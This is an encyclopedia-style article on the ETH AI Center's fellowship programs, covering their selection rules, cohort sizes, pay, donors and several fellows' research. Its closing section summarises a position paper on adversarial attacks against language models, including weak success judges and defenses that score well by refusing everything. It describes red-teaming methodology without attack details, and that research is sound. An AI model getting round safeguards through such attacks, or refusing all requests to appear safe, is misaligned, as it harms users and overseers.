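# The ETH AI Center's doctoral and postdoctoral fellowships

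## The founding of the Center and the first fellowship rules, 2020

The ETH AI Center is the university-wide center for research on artificial intelligence (AI) at ETH Zurich, a Swiss federal university of science and technology. It opened on 20 October 2020. The Center runs two competitive fellowship programs, one for doctoral students and one for postdoctoral researchers. Both pay a salary and assign each fellow two supervisors, usually professors from different fields, such as machine learning and either health or robotics.

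Researchers in many of ETH Zurich's 16 departments had worked on AI for years before the Center existed. According to ETH Zurich's press release for the opening, *ETH opens new centre for AI research* (2020), the core members were 29 professors from seven departments who specialized in AI foundations, the Center's term for the theory, methods and systems of AI. Professors from other departments could join as associate members. *Healthy newborns thanks to artifical intelligence*, an article for the 2020 annual report of the ETH Board, which oversees ETH, gives a much larger figure of 81 professorships across all 16 departments, probably because it includes associ
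members. Andreas Krause, a professor at ETH's Institute for Machine Learning, became chairman. The executive director, Alexander Ilic, was an entrepreneur who had most recently headed the Swiss branch of Magic Leap, an American maker of mixed-reality goggles.

The idea had advocates outside the university. ZHET (2020), a Zurich group concerned with ethics and technology, said its campaign for such a center began with a letter it sent to ETH's president and rector on 8 July 2018. It is unknown whether the letter influenced the decision.

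From the start the Center belonged to the European Laboratory for Learning and Intelligent Systems (ELLIS), a network of AI research groups founded in December 2018. Cyber Valley's *ELLIS inaugurates 30 research units at leading institutions across Europe* lists Krause as head of the Zurich unit. As a member, the Center encouraged its doctoral students to spend time at one of 29 partner institutes abroad, according to *Swiss research excellence for trustworthy AI*, an article by SwissCore, the Swiss research liaison office in Brussels.

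### Why the Center wanted fellows

At the opening, Detlef Günther, ETH's vice president for research, said the fellowships would let the university train people to carry out AI projects across disciplines. The university's example of such a project was an app that could use four indicators to predict jaundice in newborns 48 hours before the first symptoms. About 60 percent of babies show symptoms, and the disease becomes critical in roughly a tenth of those affected. Advance warning matters when mothers and babies leave the hospital early. Julia Vogt, a professor of medical data science, credited close work between AI researchers and doctors. ETH said such work is difficult because the two groups think differently and often know little about each other's specialty.

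Vogt and her colleagues had collaborated across fields before the Center existed, so such work was possible without fellowships. Krause wanted researchers to do more than apply existing methods in new fields. He told the ETH Board that they should develop new methods together with the people who would use them, and gave as an example the question of what a neural network must look like to solve problems in chemistry. Ilic similarly argued to Swissinfo, the Swiss public broadcaster's international service, that an application changes the AI and the changed AI opens up further applications. On this view, a doctoral student who knows only AI, or only the field where it is applied, will miss part of the problem.

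The Center planned to house its fellows together. Doctoral fellows would have their main offices there rather than in their supervisors' departments, and the Center invited start-ups into the same building. Ilic told SwissCore that a physical space was important because motivated people have spontaneous ideas while they get coffee. He offered no other evidence, and the first months were a poor test of the idea because the Covid-19 pandemic kept the Center's members from meeting as often as they wanted, he told Swissinfo.

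The third motive was commercial. Ilic observed in 2020 that Switzerland consistently ranks high in innovation but produces few or no large technology companies, and that many AI students get job offers before they graduate. His own company, Dacuda, had followed a common path, starting as an ETH spin-off and going to Magic Leap in 2017 (Greater Zurich Area, *ETH opens new AI center*). He wanted to bring research and industry closer together and encourage students to pursue start-up ideas during their studies. Krause also spoke of training both entrepreneurs and researchers.

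SwissCore's report of this diagnosis includes no figures from Ilic. The two problems he described also need different remedies. The shortage of large companies may have more to do with capital and the size of the home market than with the training of doctoral students. Early job offers, however, were a direct problem for doctoral programs, which had to persuade students who could start work at once to spend three or four more years at a university.

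### The doctorate as a job

Doctoral students are paid during those years, as nearly all of them at ETH are both students and employees of the university. ETH Zurich's *Verordnung über das wissenschaftliche Personal der Eidgenössischen Technischen Hochschule Zürich* (2014), the ordinance on its scientific staff, sets the terms. Doctoral students work as assistants, normally full-time, for at most six years. They spend at least 70 percent of their working time on the thesis, the research behind it and their own coursework. They spend the rest on teaching and general duties, in amounts that each department sets. The ordinance has five pay rates for doctoral students, from 47,040 to 70,300 Swiss francs in the first year.

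Admission to an ordinary doctorate depends on a single professor. *Information for Doctoral Candidates*, a 2014 ETH Zurich brochure, advised applicants to start by finding a professor willing to supervise them. They could write to one at any time of year, even if the professor had not advertised a position. Under the *Ordinance on Doctoral Studies ETH Zürich* (2008), which still applied when the Center opened, the admission procedure could not begin until a supervisor had agreed in writing. The student then had a year to submit a research plan. Students also had to complete at least 12 credits of coursework, or 300 to 360 hours, with a third of it outside their research field, and take an oral examination on the thesis within six years of enrolling.

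A postdoctoral position is a temporary research job for someone who has finished a doctorate, and it leads to no further degree. Many scientists take one to build a record of independent work before they apply for a professorship. At ETH, postdoctoral researchers are also assistants under the staff ordinance, with the same limit of six years. They pursue their own research, contribute to other projects and take on teaching and research duties for the professor or unit they report to.

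### How the Center chose its first doctoral fellows

The ETH AI Center (2020) published its first rules, *Guidelines for ETH AI Center Doctoral Fellowships*, in the month it opened. The guidelines invited applications for salaried jobs starting by September 2021. The university's press release had misleadingly described the fellows as young scientists already recruited from around the world and awarded scholarships.

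Applicants needed a master's degree in computer science, physics, engineering, applied mathematics or another relevant field. They also needed an excellent record and had to meet ETH's general conditions for a doctorate. The Center explicitly encouraged applications from women and from people with disabilities. Each applicant submitted

- a detailed CV, with any publications and awards;
- a letter of one or two pages on their motivation and the research area that interested them;
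- scanned transcripts of their degrees;
- the names of two or three referees, whose letters had to arrive by the same deadline.

Candidates applied to the Center without needing a full research proposal or a professor's prior support. In a reversal of the usual order, a committee selected them before they learned who their prospective supervisors would be, and the detailed research plan came after that. This was presumably an easier way in for people from abroad with no contacts in Zurich, but it also meant committing to a program before knowing exactly what the thesis would be about.

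The Center allowed 10 to 14 weeks from submission to the final answer. Faculty members assessed the written applications in weeks four to six, and in week six a Doctoral Selection Committee drew up the short list. The Center sent interview invitations over the following two weeks. Interviews took place between weeks eight and twelve, by video or in Zurich, and the Center paid for travel. The committee decided between weeks nine and thirteen, and the Center emailed the result to applicants and supervisors about a week later. Rejected applicants could apply again.

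Candidates began the interview with a short talk about a past research project, such as a bachelor's or master's thesis, an internship or work at a start-up. The interviewers then asked about their scientific development, the research area in their letter, the skills they would bring to the Center and their career plans. Some candidates might also have to solve problems or write a few lines of code.

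The ETH AI Center gave the most weight to scientific aptitude. It judged this by candidates' past performance and potential, their competence in their chosen area of AI, and their track record "relative to opportunities and career stage", a standard that protects people who have had less chance to publish. It also considered whether the fellowship suited candidates' career goals and whether their research interests matched the Center's vision. The second group of criteria concerned what the 2020 rules call the "impact area", a field such as medicine, finance or robotics in which the fellow would apply AI. Assessors looked for relevant skills, an aptitude for work in a mixed team, and likely contributions to the Center's community. They also looked for an interest in founding companies or bringing research to market in other ways, which made Ilic's commercial aim part of the selection.

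The Center did not publish weights for these criteria. Applicants could tell that aptitude came first and that fit with an application area would be "taken into consideration", but not whether, for example, a year in a hospital laboratory would make up for having few publications. The guidelines also did not name the members of the committee.

### One supervisor and a second advisor

In 2020, a fellow's two supervisors had unequal roles, whereas later calls made them equal. One of the Center's core professors, a specialist in AI foundations, supervised the thesis, and a second professor, typically from an application area, served as an additional advisor. The supervisor was to contact the new fellow after selection to arrange the match, so the second professor had no formal part in choosing the person they would advise. It is also unclear how firm the arrangement was, because the overview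 states that fellows "will also benefit" from a second faculty member, while a later passage describes close collaboration with one only as "desired".

Even in this weaker form, the arrangement went beyond what ETH then required. Under the 2008 ordinance a supervisor could appoint additional mentors "if necessary", and many doctoral students could expect to have only one professor until a co-examiner joined to help judge the thesis. ETH Zurich's *Ordinance on the Doctorate at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology Zurich* (2021) has required every doctoral student to have a second advisor since 1 January 2022, though supervisors of students already enrolled had until June or December of that year to name one. The second advisor must be academically qualified but need not come from another field, so the pairing of fields remained particular to the Center after 2022.

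European AI research also had a precedent for pairing supervisors. The ELLIS doctoral program, which was recruiting that same autumn, gave each student two supervisors in different countries and required at least six months at the partner institution, according to the ELLIS call. The second supervisor was another specialist in machine learning or a related area, whereas the Center's fellows could work across disciplines while staying in one city.

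### Terms of the first fellowships

The Center promised 10 to 15 doctoral fellowships a year, but by its call for 2026 the number had fallen to between 5 and 8. Each fellowship ran for three years. The selection committee could give a fellow who was making good progress up to one more year to finish the thesis, without another interview. ETH's limit for the doctoral examination was six years, so a thesis could take two years longer than even an extended fellowship, and the guidelines contain no provision for that gap.

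Fellows had much the same duties as other doctoral students. They earned course credits, helped the Center's faculty with teaching and documented their progress for both their doctoral program and the Center. The Center also expected them to take an active part in its workshops, summer schools and other events. They could choose to follow an entrepreneurial or industry track. Pay followed "the ETH standard (100%)", which does not specify which of the university's five rates the first fellows received.

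### The missing postdoctoral rules

No comparable rules for postdoctoral fellows survive in the public record from 2020, although the doctoral guidelines mention "fellowship programs" in the plural. The earliest dated postdoctoral call is Zurbrügg's *ETH AI Center Fellowship Opportunities* (2021), a message to a mailing list for women in machine learning, which announced a deadline of 15 December 2021. This cannot have been the first round, because nine days before the deadline ETH Foundation's *Researchers looking into AI* (2021) already counted 8 postdoctoral researchers at the Center, alongside 17 doctoral students. The procedure and criteria by which the Center chose those eight remain unknown.

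ETH has a separate, university-wide postdoctoral fellowship that is easy to mistake for the Center's. It is open to all fields and older than the Center. In its guidelines of January 2020, ETH Zurich (2020) required a joint application from the candidate and a host professor, who would act as the fellow's mentor. That program was also larger than the Center's. In answers to applicants' questions from the same month, ETH Zurich (2020) gave figures of about 28 places a year and a first-year salary of 88,600 francs. Its rules don't show how the Center picked its first postdoctoral fellows, because they require the candidate to have already found a single host professor.

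## Recruitment, cohort sizes, pay and funding, 2021 to 2026

The first doctoral intake was slightly larger than the 10 to 15 planned. The ETH Foundation, the university's fundraising body, counted 17 doctoral fellows on 6 December 2021. Presumably all of them came through the 2020 call, because the doctoral deadline for the second call had passed only six days earlier.

Later intakes were smaller. In a mailing-list message, *PhD in Machine Learning/Artificial Intelligence @ ETH AI Center*, Gharibi (2022) announced 5 to 8 doctoral places for 2023. For both 2025 and 2026, the Center offered 5 to 8 doctoral places and 5 to 8 postdoctoral places. Even the top of this range is below the minimum promised in 2020. In these calls, the Center gave no reason for the cut. It is unclear whether the cut began with the 2022 or 2023 cohort, because Zurbrügg did not mention the number of places when she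 advertised the 2022 fellowships.

The doctoral program may be growing again. *AI Admissions Scholarships 2027 At ETH Zurich Center For Foreign Applicants* (Morgan, 2026) gives a figure of about 8 to 12 doctoral places for 2027. *ETH AI Center Fellowships 2027 in Switzerland* (Muhammad, 2026) lists postdoctoral fellowships for that year too. Both appeared on websites that collect scholarship notices, so the increase is less certain than the numbers in the Center's own calls.

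| Call for | Application deadline | Doctoral places | Postdoctoral places |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Autumn 2020 | 10–15 | Unknown |
| 2022 | 30 November 2021 (doctoral), 15 December 2021 (postdoctoral) | Unknown | Unknown |
| 2023 | 30 November 2022 | 5–8 | Unknown |
| 2025 | 19 November 2024 | 5–8 | 5–8 |
| 2026 | 7 November 2025 | 5–8 | 5–8 |
| 2027 | 27 October 2026 (doctoral) | About 8–12 | Unknown |

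The call for 2024 is missing because no copy is readily available.

The doctoral deadline has moved forward by almost five weeks since 2021, and some listings give the wrong date. ETH Zurich's *ETH AI Center Post-Doc Fellowships 2026* (2025) set a postdoctoral deadline of 7 November 2025. A jobs website's notice, *ETH AI Center Doctoral Fellowships, ETH Zurich, Switzerland*, gives the same date for doctoral applicants. A listing for ETH Zurich on the academic website World Wide gives 19 November 2025, but it is for the 2025 cohort, whose deadline was 19 November 2024, so the year is probably a mistake. In 2024, ETH Zurich's *ETH AI Center Doctoral Fellowships* (2024) appeared on a job board with a closing date of 9 November at the top and 19 November in the text.

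### More professors, fewer places

The Center's faculty grew while the doctoral intake shrank. The ETH Foundation counted about 102 professors in December 2021, and Gharibi cited over 110 professorships a year later. By October 2025 the Center had more than 120, including five research groups from the University of Zurich and the University of St. Gallen.

ETH AI Center's *Promotion of ETH AI Fellowship Program 2023* shows that the later totals include affiliated professors, so the ETH Board's figure of 81 for 2020 is probably a fairer starting point than the 29 core members. On that basis, the faculty grew by about half, while the number of doctoral places offered each year fell by about half. An intake of 10 to 16 fellows needs 20 to 32 supervisors if nobody takes more than one, so at most about a quarter of the professors can take on a new fellow in a given year.

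### An estimate of how many fellows are in post

The Center does not appear to publish its current number of fellows, but its calls allow a rough estimate, assuming that each intake has 5 to 8 doctoral and 5 to 8 postdoctoral fellows, that the Center fills every place and that nobody leaves early.

At any time there would be between 15 doctoral fellows (if 5 start each year and stay for three years) and 32 (if 8 start each year and all stay for the possible fourth year). Postdoctoral fellowships last two years, which adds 10 to 16 people, for a total of 25 to 48.

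According to Immigration Policy Lab's *Associate to the Directors at ETH AI Center* (2026), a job advertisement, the Center has over 1,500 associated doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers. Fellows would be about 2 to 3 percent of them, and the rest presumably work in the member professors' own groups on ordinary contracts. If the Center took 8 to 12 doctoral fellows every year from 2027, the total number of fellows would eventually rise to between 34 and 64.

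### Changes in the rules

The two supervisors had unequal roles in 2020 but equal weight by the call for 2023. In its doctoral call for 2025, the ETH AI Center still described them somewhat tentatively as "envisaged to carry equal weights". A year later it wrote that they "will carry equal weight". The Center did not explain in these calls what happens if the two disagree.

The supervisors must come from different fields, but neither has to work in an application area, so a project can lie entirely within AI foundations, for example by combining machine learning theory and computer hardware. The 2020 rules were more restrictive about such projects.

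Fellows now work on a project they propose themselves, whereas the first applicants only had to describe a research area. The difference may be smaller in practice, because doctoral applicants still choose from lists of topics to give the Center an idea of "a potential research direction". This suggests that many apply without a finished plan.

Doctoral candidates can also influence who supervises them. The 2025 and 2026 application forms let them state preferences for particular professors, and the Center's guidelines list the faculty and their research interests.

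The Center has described the optional entrepreneurial or industry track in almost the same words since 2020.

Applicants no longer need to have finished their previous degree when they apply. For 2025, the ETH AI Center accepted postdoctoral candidates who were less than 12 months from completing their thesis. For 2026, it required them to finish the doctorate at least three months before the fellowship began, and by June 2026 at the latest. Doctoral applicants for 2027 face a similar rule for their master's degree, according to Morgan.

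### Changes in the research topics

The lists of topics for doctoral applicants changed considerably between the calls for 2025 and 2026. The number of application areas fell from 16 to 11. The Center dropped

- AI for social good;
- architecture and construction;
- computational biology;
- computational social science;
- the future of work, ethics, and social and policy implications;
- smart cities and mobility.

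It added quantum computing. The new entries among the AI foundations included foundation models, which are large models that developers can adapt to many tasks, and AI agents, which carry out tasks with some independence. Interpretability, fairness and neuroscience no longer had their own entries.

The Center may still have accepted work on the topics missing from the 2026 list. Both lists used the phrase "including but not limited to", and the 2026 list had a broad entry for trustworthy AI systems that could cover interpretability and fairness. The introduction to the 2026 call still mentioned architecture and the future of work. However, a candidate in computational social science would have found it harder to match their work to a topic in the 2026 form than in the previous one.

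### Finding applicants abroad

The Center advertised well beyond Switzerland. On 10 November 2021 Zurbrügg, a student assistant at the Center, wrote to the Women in Machine Learning mailing list. She asked members to pass the call on to their students and said that the Center was especially trying to increase diversity in AI research. She sent the message 20 days before the doctoral deadline, which left little time to arrange reference letters.

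A year later Gharibi posted the doctoral call to Machine Learning News, a general mailing list, six days before the deadline. The list's web archive shows 1,060 views for that message, compared with 131 for the appeal to Women in Machine Learning. The archive does not show how many people read either message by email or how many of them applied.

Organizations abroad also circulated the calls. LIP6, a computer science laboratory in Paris, posted the ETH AI Center's doctoral call for 2023 on its website. An institute at the Warsaw University of Technology published the Center's promotional notice for the same year, but called the fellowships an "internship program" and a "scholarship", so readers may not have realized that these were salaried jobs lasting two or three years. In 2024 Cyber Valley, a German AI network, listed both the doctoral and the postdoctoral calls.

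The ETH AI Center continued to encourage applications from women and people with disabilities in its postdoctoral call for 2025. It does not appear to publish the nationalities of applicants or fellows, or the share who are women, so outsiders cannot tell whether these efforts worked.

### Selection and competition

The main criteria for the 2023 fellowships were research excellence, the ability to collaborate across disciplines and an orientation toward impact, according to the notice the ETH AI Center circulated. The recent calls refer applicants to separate guidelines for the steps of the procedure.

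According to *ETH AI Center Fellowship Programs*, an unofficial guide on the website Career Aid Hub, applicants submit a CV, transcripts, a research proposal of one or two pages and the names of two possible supervisors. Two or three referees send letters, and postdoctoral applicants also record a video of two to five minutes about their research. The Center's staff screen the applications, professors evaluate them, and shortlisted candidates attend a symposium and interviews. The guide has no named author and gives no source for these steps, so it is weak evidence for the exact requirements.

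The anonymous post *AI Center Doctoral Fellowship* on The GradCafe, where people report their application results, supports at least the part about the symposium. The applicant received an invitation on 15 January 2025, attended a symposium with about 30 candidates on 28 and 29 January, and got an offer on 23 March.

The invitation came about 8 weeks after the deadline and the symposium about 10, which fits the timetable in the 2020 rules. The offer came after almost 18 weeks, but the rules had allowed at most 14. This is one candidate's experience, and others may have heard sooner.

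The same writer said that about 800 people applied and about 10 were selected. That would mean a little over 1 percent of applicants succeeded, and about one in three of the people at the symposium. The writer did not explain where the 800 came from. Ten is also more than the 5 to 8 places in the call, although the Center may have made more offers than it had places. The writer was struck by the strength of the other candidates, including a first author of a paper in *Nature*, and advised applicants to communicate frequently with the professor they hoped to work with.

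These unofficial figures are the only ones available for applicants and acceptances. The GradCafe page also shows an acceptance rate of 56.5 percent, but the website calculates that from its users' reports about ETH as a whole. ETH Zurich is more open about its separate, university-wide postdoctoral program. In November 2024 it told applicants that it selected about 26 fellows a year and interviewed about twice as many.

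### Pay

Doctoral fellows receive "rate 5", the highest of ETH's five pay rates for doctoral students. The calls for 2025 and 2026 specify this rate, and the first-year salary in the call for 2023 matched the top rate in the university's staff ordinance. Pay rises automatically each year.

| Fellowship and call | First year (CHF) | Second year (CHF) | Third year (CHF) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctoral, 2023 | 70,300 | 75,300 | 80,320 |
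| Doctoral, 2025 | 72,800 | 78,000 | 83,200 |
| Doctoral, 2026 | 73,100 | 78,300 | 83,500 |
| Postdoctoral, 2025 | 92,200 | 96,900 | – |
| Postdoctoral, 2026 | 92,500 | 97,200 | – |

First-year doctoral pay rose by 4 percent between the calls for 2023 and 2026. In October 2026, Morgan found the 2026 salaries still listed on the Center's website and advised applicants for 2027 to check the amount in their offer. How much more a doctoral fellow earns than other doctoral students depends on the department, since an ordinary doctoral student at ETH could be on any of the five rates.

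Postdoctoral fellows also get five weeks of vacation. The benefits ETH Zurich advertised to them include four months of paid maternity leave, ten days of paid paternity leave and childcare subsidies.

At the 2026 rates, a doctoral fellow earns 234,900 francs over three years and a postdoctoral fellow 189,700 over two. Salaries for one full intake of 10 to 16 fellows therefore total between 2.1 and 3.4 million francs, excluding the employer's social security contributions, research expenses and any fourth doctoral year.

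### Donors

Private donors pay for at least part of the fellowships. In 2021 the ETH Zurich Foundation named the funders as private individuals and the Heidi Ras Stiftung, a charitable foundation. The ETH Zurich Foundation also raises money from the public. Its appeal *Artificial intelligence* (2024) called the fellowships one of the Center's main pillars and said that donations would support talented researchers "from the entire world".

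The Dieter Schwarz Foundation, a German charity, has since also become a funder. *Talent for advanced AI* (Rietz, 2025) names two doctoral fellows the foundation supports, Paola Malsot and Riccardo De Santi. The foundation's managing director, Reinhold Geilsdörfer, told Rietz that it funds AI researchers "to ensure a responsible digital transformation" and as part of a long-term partnership with ETH.

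The fellowships are a small part of that partnership. The foundation is also paying for an ETH teaching and research center in Zurich and the German city of Heilbronn, where ETH expected the first professors to start in 2026, according to ETH Zurich Foundation's *Annual Report 2025*. The report lists the Dieter Schwarz Foundation, the Heidi Ras Stiftung and IBM Research among ETH's donors but does not break down their gifts by program, so it is unclear how much each gives for fellowships or whether ETH pays for some of the places itself.

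IBM Research has a more direct connection to the content of the work. In the doctoral call for 2026, the ETH AI Center marked five topics as "supported by IBM Research":

- foundational AI for linear algebra, the mathematics of vectors and matrices;
- AI agents for data integration, which means combining data from different sources;
- 3D representation learning for physics-based simulation;
- ultra-compact visual language models, which process both images and text;
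- AI for quantum computing.

The Center marked no sponsored topics in its doctoral call for 2025 or its postdoctoral call for 2026. IBM was already interested in the Center in 2021, when Alessandro Curioni, the head of IBM's research laboratory in Zurich, told the ETH Foundation that universities and companies should actively look for ways to work together on AI, because many of the main questions are both theoretical and practical.

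The Center did not say how many of the 5 to 8 doctoral places depended on IBM's support, how much IBM would pay, or whether IBM researchers would help choose or supervise the fellows. Applicants could select other topics, and the Center promised in its call that every fellow would have a project of their own. Fellows on a sponsored topic would presumably have less freedom to choose their project, since IBM had helped define the topic.

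## What fellows have researched under two supervisors

In 2020 the ETH AI Center offered doctoral applicants 11 topics in AI foundations and 9 application areas. In its call for 2026, it listed 10 topics and 11 areas. Several of the changes reflect the rise of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

| Subject | 2020 list | 2026 list |
|---|---|---|
| Safety, reliability and robustness | Yes | Yes |
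| Privacy | Privacy-preserving systems | Security and privacy |
| Language | Natural language understanding | Large language models and natural language understanding |
| Foundation models | No | Yes |
| AI agents | No | Yes, with human-AI collaboration |
| Interpretability | Yes | No |
| Fairness and bias | Yes | No |
| Future of work, ethics and policy | Yes | No |
| Education | No | Yes |

The 2020 list was as open-ended as the later ones. For example, one of the earliest fellows chose education, which was not on the list.

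### Language models as tutors

Jakub Mačina, who publishes as Macina, was teaching at ETH in 2021 and probably belonged to the first cohort. On his website, he lists his supervisors as Mrinmaya Sachan, a computer scientist who works on language models, and Manu Kapur, a professor of learning sciences. He also puts the fellowship's acceptance rate at under 4 percent, while a later applicant reported about 1 percent. Both figures are unofficial.

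Kapur developed a teaching method called productive failure. As Zeller (2025) describes it in *Smarter learning with AI*, students first try problems that are still too hard for them, which makes them use what they already know and makes the later explanation more effective. Chatbots usually answer at once, but Mačina wants language models to respond with hints and questions. The Asuera Stiftung, a foundation, pays for his fellowship, and Zeller writes that donations largely make the fellowships possible.

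*MathTutorBench* (Macina, Daheim and colleagues, 2025) measures how well existing models teach. It tests eight models on seven tasks, including solving math word problems, finding a student's first mistake and writing a teacher's next reply. Replies are hard to grade because many different ones can be good, so the researchers trained a small scoring model on pairs of replies in which one met more of their criteria for good teaching, such as asking a guiding question without giving away the solution. They checked the scorer on 482 replies by novice teachers that expert teachers had improved. It chose the expert's version 84 percent of the time, compared with less than 70 percent for general-purpose models used as judges.

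The scorer then compared each model's replies with those of human teachers. These are the results for five of the eight models:

| Model | Problems solved | Replies preferred to a teacher's | The same, in longer dialogues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 88% | 6% | 5% |
| SocraticLM | 73% | 39% | 28% |
| GPT-4o | 90% | 50% | 46% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 60% | 64% | 45% |
| LearnLM 1.5 Pro | 94% | 64% | 66% |

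SocraticLM is a version of Qwen2.5-Math trained further for tutoring. It teaches much better than the original but solves fewer problems, and Macina and colleagues concluded that the two skills trade off against each other. But the trade-off can't be strict, because LearnLM, Google's tutoring model, solved the most problems and tied for the best replies. The small Llama model matched LearnLM in short dialogues despite failing 40 percent of the problems, so a reply can probably earn a high score for its manner alone. The benchmark doesn't measure whether students learn. Macina and colleagues meant it as a quick way to choose models for studies with real students.

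The models in that test are now old, but newer models are still better at solving problems than at teaching. Shi, Ren and colleagues (2026) found in *From Solver to Tutor* that leading models did very well on tasks with checkable answers but struggled to apply teaching principles. Further training on teaching material helped considerably.

Mačina has also worked on such training. In *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025) trained a tutor through reinforcement learning, in which a model practices and is rewarded for good results. The tutor practiced with simulated students, so the researchers needed no human labels. They could adjust how much the reward depended on good teaching and how much on the student reaching the right answer. The finished model was fairly small, with 7 billion parameters, but performed about as well as larger commercial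 models such as LearnLM.

Another fellow, Ido Hakimi, co-authored both papers. Hakimi and the fellow Barna Pásztor also helped develop Apertus, the open Swiss language model released in September 2025. Mačina uses Apertus in his tutoring research, according to Zeller. Building such a model takes a large team, unlike the individual projects in the fellowship calls.

### The limits of a transformer

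Jiaoda Li, who also began a doctorate in 2021, works on theory. Ryan Cotterell supervises Li, and Sachan co-supervises. Both professors study language, so this project lies within AI foundations.

Nearly all large language models are transformers, a type of neural network that uses a mechanism called attention to weigh the earlier parts of a text. Li and Cotterell (2025), in *Characterizing the Expressivity of Transformer Language Models*, asked which patterns a transformer can recognize at all. They assumed that it calculates with fixed precision, as a real computer does. Earlier theorists had often assumed unlimited precision, which makes transformers look more capable than they are.

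They proved that such a transformer can recognize exactly the patterns that one simple logic can describe. The logic has statements about single symbols ("this symbol is an *a*"), the words "and" and "not", and one time operator, "at some earlier point". It can express "the text contains an *a*" and "the text begins with an *a*" (there is an *a* with nothing before it), but not "the text ends with an *a*".

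Equivalently, the transformer can recognize a pattern only if some machine that reads a text one symbol at a time, changing its state as it goes, can do so without ever returning to a state it has left. A machine that checks whether a text ends with an *a* has to switch back and forth between states as the latest symbol changes from *a* to something else and back. A machine that checks parity, meaning whether a symbol has appeared an odd or even number of times, also has to return to earlier states, so the transformer can recognize neither pattern.

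The proof has two directions. To show that the logic can describe every such transformer, Li and Cotterell used the fact that a computer rounds very small numbers to zero. Attention spreads a fixed total weight over the earlier symbols, so only a limited number of them can have any weight left after rounding. The same rounding makes it harder to prove the other direction, that a transformer can carry out the logic's "at some earlier point". If too many earlier symbols match, all their weights round to zero and the transformer can't detect them. Li and Cotterell solved this with a second layer. The first layer marks matching symbols that have another match before them, which it can do only near the beginning, before the weights round to zero. The marked symbols are few enough for the second layer to find them reliably.

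They also trained transformers on 12 artificial languages, using strings of up to 40 symbols, and tested them on strings of 41 to 500. They ran the training 15 times for each language. On each of the five languages that the theory allows, at least one run reached 100 percent accuracy. On the other seven, the best result was 90 percent, and for parity it was 52 percent, hardly better than guessing. An older type of network, the LSTM, reached 100 percent on all 12, so the training data were sufficient.

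The match between theory and experiment is impressive, although 15 failed runs would prove little without the theorem. Some runs failed even on the permitted languages, with an average of 89 percent on one of them, so a transformer does not always learn what it can express. The main proof also concerns a simplified transformer with no direct information about each symbol's position, which Li and Cotterell treated separately.

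### Errors in maps of tumors

Paola Malsot came to the Center in late 2023 with a bachelor's degree in life sciences and a master's in theoretical physics. Her supervisors are Gunnar Rätsch and Valentina Boeva. She works on spatial transcriptomics, a technique that measures which genes are active at each place in a tissue sample. Researchers can use it to study how a tumor interacts with the immune cells around it, which could help them design better cancer treatments.

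The measurements contain errors, and Malsot develops AI methods to find and correct them. For instance, a misplaced signal might make two kinds of cells appear to touch when they do not. She told Rietz that language models work well partly because people have already structured and cleaned the text, whereas biological data are "noisy and complex". Combining the maps with other kinds of molecular data is also difficult. In June 2025, Rietz described the project's aims but no results, so it is too early to judge the methods.

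### A mathematical measure of surprise

Riccardo De Santi started in December 2023 and has three supervisors, one more than fellows are promised. Andreas Krause and Niao He work on machine learning, and Kjell Jorner works on digital chemistry. De Santi wants to help chemists search for new drugs, materials and catalysts. Generative models can already produce new molecules, but most are similar to those in their training data.

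De Santi, Vlastelica and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Maximum Entropy Manifold Exploration via Diffusion Models*, developed a way to push a diffusion model toward rarer designs. A diffusion model learns to turn random noise into realistic images or molecules. The surprise of a design *x* is −log *q*(*x*), where *q*(*x*) is the probability that the original model gives to it. A design that the model produces a tenth of the time has a surprise of about 2.3, and one that it produces a thousandth of the time has a surprise of about 6.9.

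Rewarding surprise alone would drive the model toward nonsense, so the researchers added a penalty for moving away from the original. The new model, with probabilities *p*(*x*), should maximize

average surprise − α × KL(*p*, *q*)

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log *p*(*x*) − log *q*(*x*) over the new model's designs. The penalty becomes infinite if the new model produces anything the original never would. A large α keeps the new model close to the original, and a small α lets it explore more.

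At α = 1, the two terms containing *q*(*x*) cancel, which leaves the average of −log *p*(*x*). This is the entropy of the new model, and it is highest when the model spreads its output evenly over everything the original could produce. In theory, one round of perfect training is therefore enough.

It is hard to calculate *q*(*x*) for something as complex as an image, but the researchers' training method needs only the direction in which surprise increases. A diffusion model already estimates the opposite direction, known as the score, to turn noise into data, so they reversed the score's sign and used the result as the training signal. Since real training is imperfect, they repeated the procedure, each time measuring surprise against the latest model. They proved that the process eventually reaches the most even spread if the training errors shrink fast enough, though the proof guarantees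 only extremely slow progress.

They tested the method on an artificial data set, where four rounds gave a much more even spread, and on Stable Diffusion 1.5, a model that makes images from text. Over three rounds with the prompt "A creative architecture.", a standard measure of distance from the original model's images rose to 10.3, fell slightly to 9.8 and then rose to 19.2. De Santi and colleagues considered the match to the prompt preserved, but the more original images scored lower on it, dropping from 22.3 to 19.9, about 11 percent.

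These tests don't yet show that the method helps chemists. An unusual building only has to look plausible, while an unusual molecule has to be stable and possible to make. The researchers suggested using low values of α where a separate program can check whether designs are valid. Rietz reported that De Santi expected the first applications in making catalysts.

### AI safety

At least three fellows work on AI safety. Javier Rando began a doctorate under Florian Tramèr and Sachan in the fall of 2023, aiming to make current and future AI systems safe for everyone, according to Rando's website. The research interests listed there include detecting dangerous abilities early and overseeing systems that surpass people at particular tasks.

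Rando, Zhang and colleagues argued in *Position* (February 2025) that research on attacks against language models has become harder to do well. A later version, for a major machine learning conference in 2026, is titled "Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress". They compared the field with earlier work on image classifiers, where researchers could limit an attacker to tiny changes in each pixel and count how often the classifier gave the wrong label. Even that problem remains largely unsolved after a decade.

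With language models, researchers first have to decide what counts as a successful attack. "Harmful" has no formal definition, and people without expert knowledge often can't tell whether a dangerous-looking answer would work. Many researchers leave the decision to another language model. Some of these judges count every answer that isn't a refusal as harmful, even a useless one. A defense may also get a nearly perfect score only because it filters text much as the judge does, so both miss the same cases.

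Researchers must also check that a defense leaves the model useful, since a model can be safe just by refusing every request. They could measure a classifier's accuracy on one task, but people use language models for many tasks, so usefulness is harder to measure. Companies also make comparisons harder by changing their models without announcing it, so a second team may not be able to repeat the first team's test.

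Rando and colleagues recommended that researchers say whether they want to expose a real danger or advance the science. They can work with loosely defined problems to expose a danger, but to advance the science they should choose narrow problems with exact definitions, so that others can compare results.

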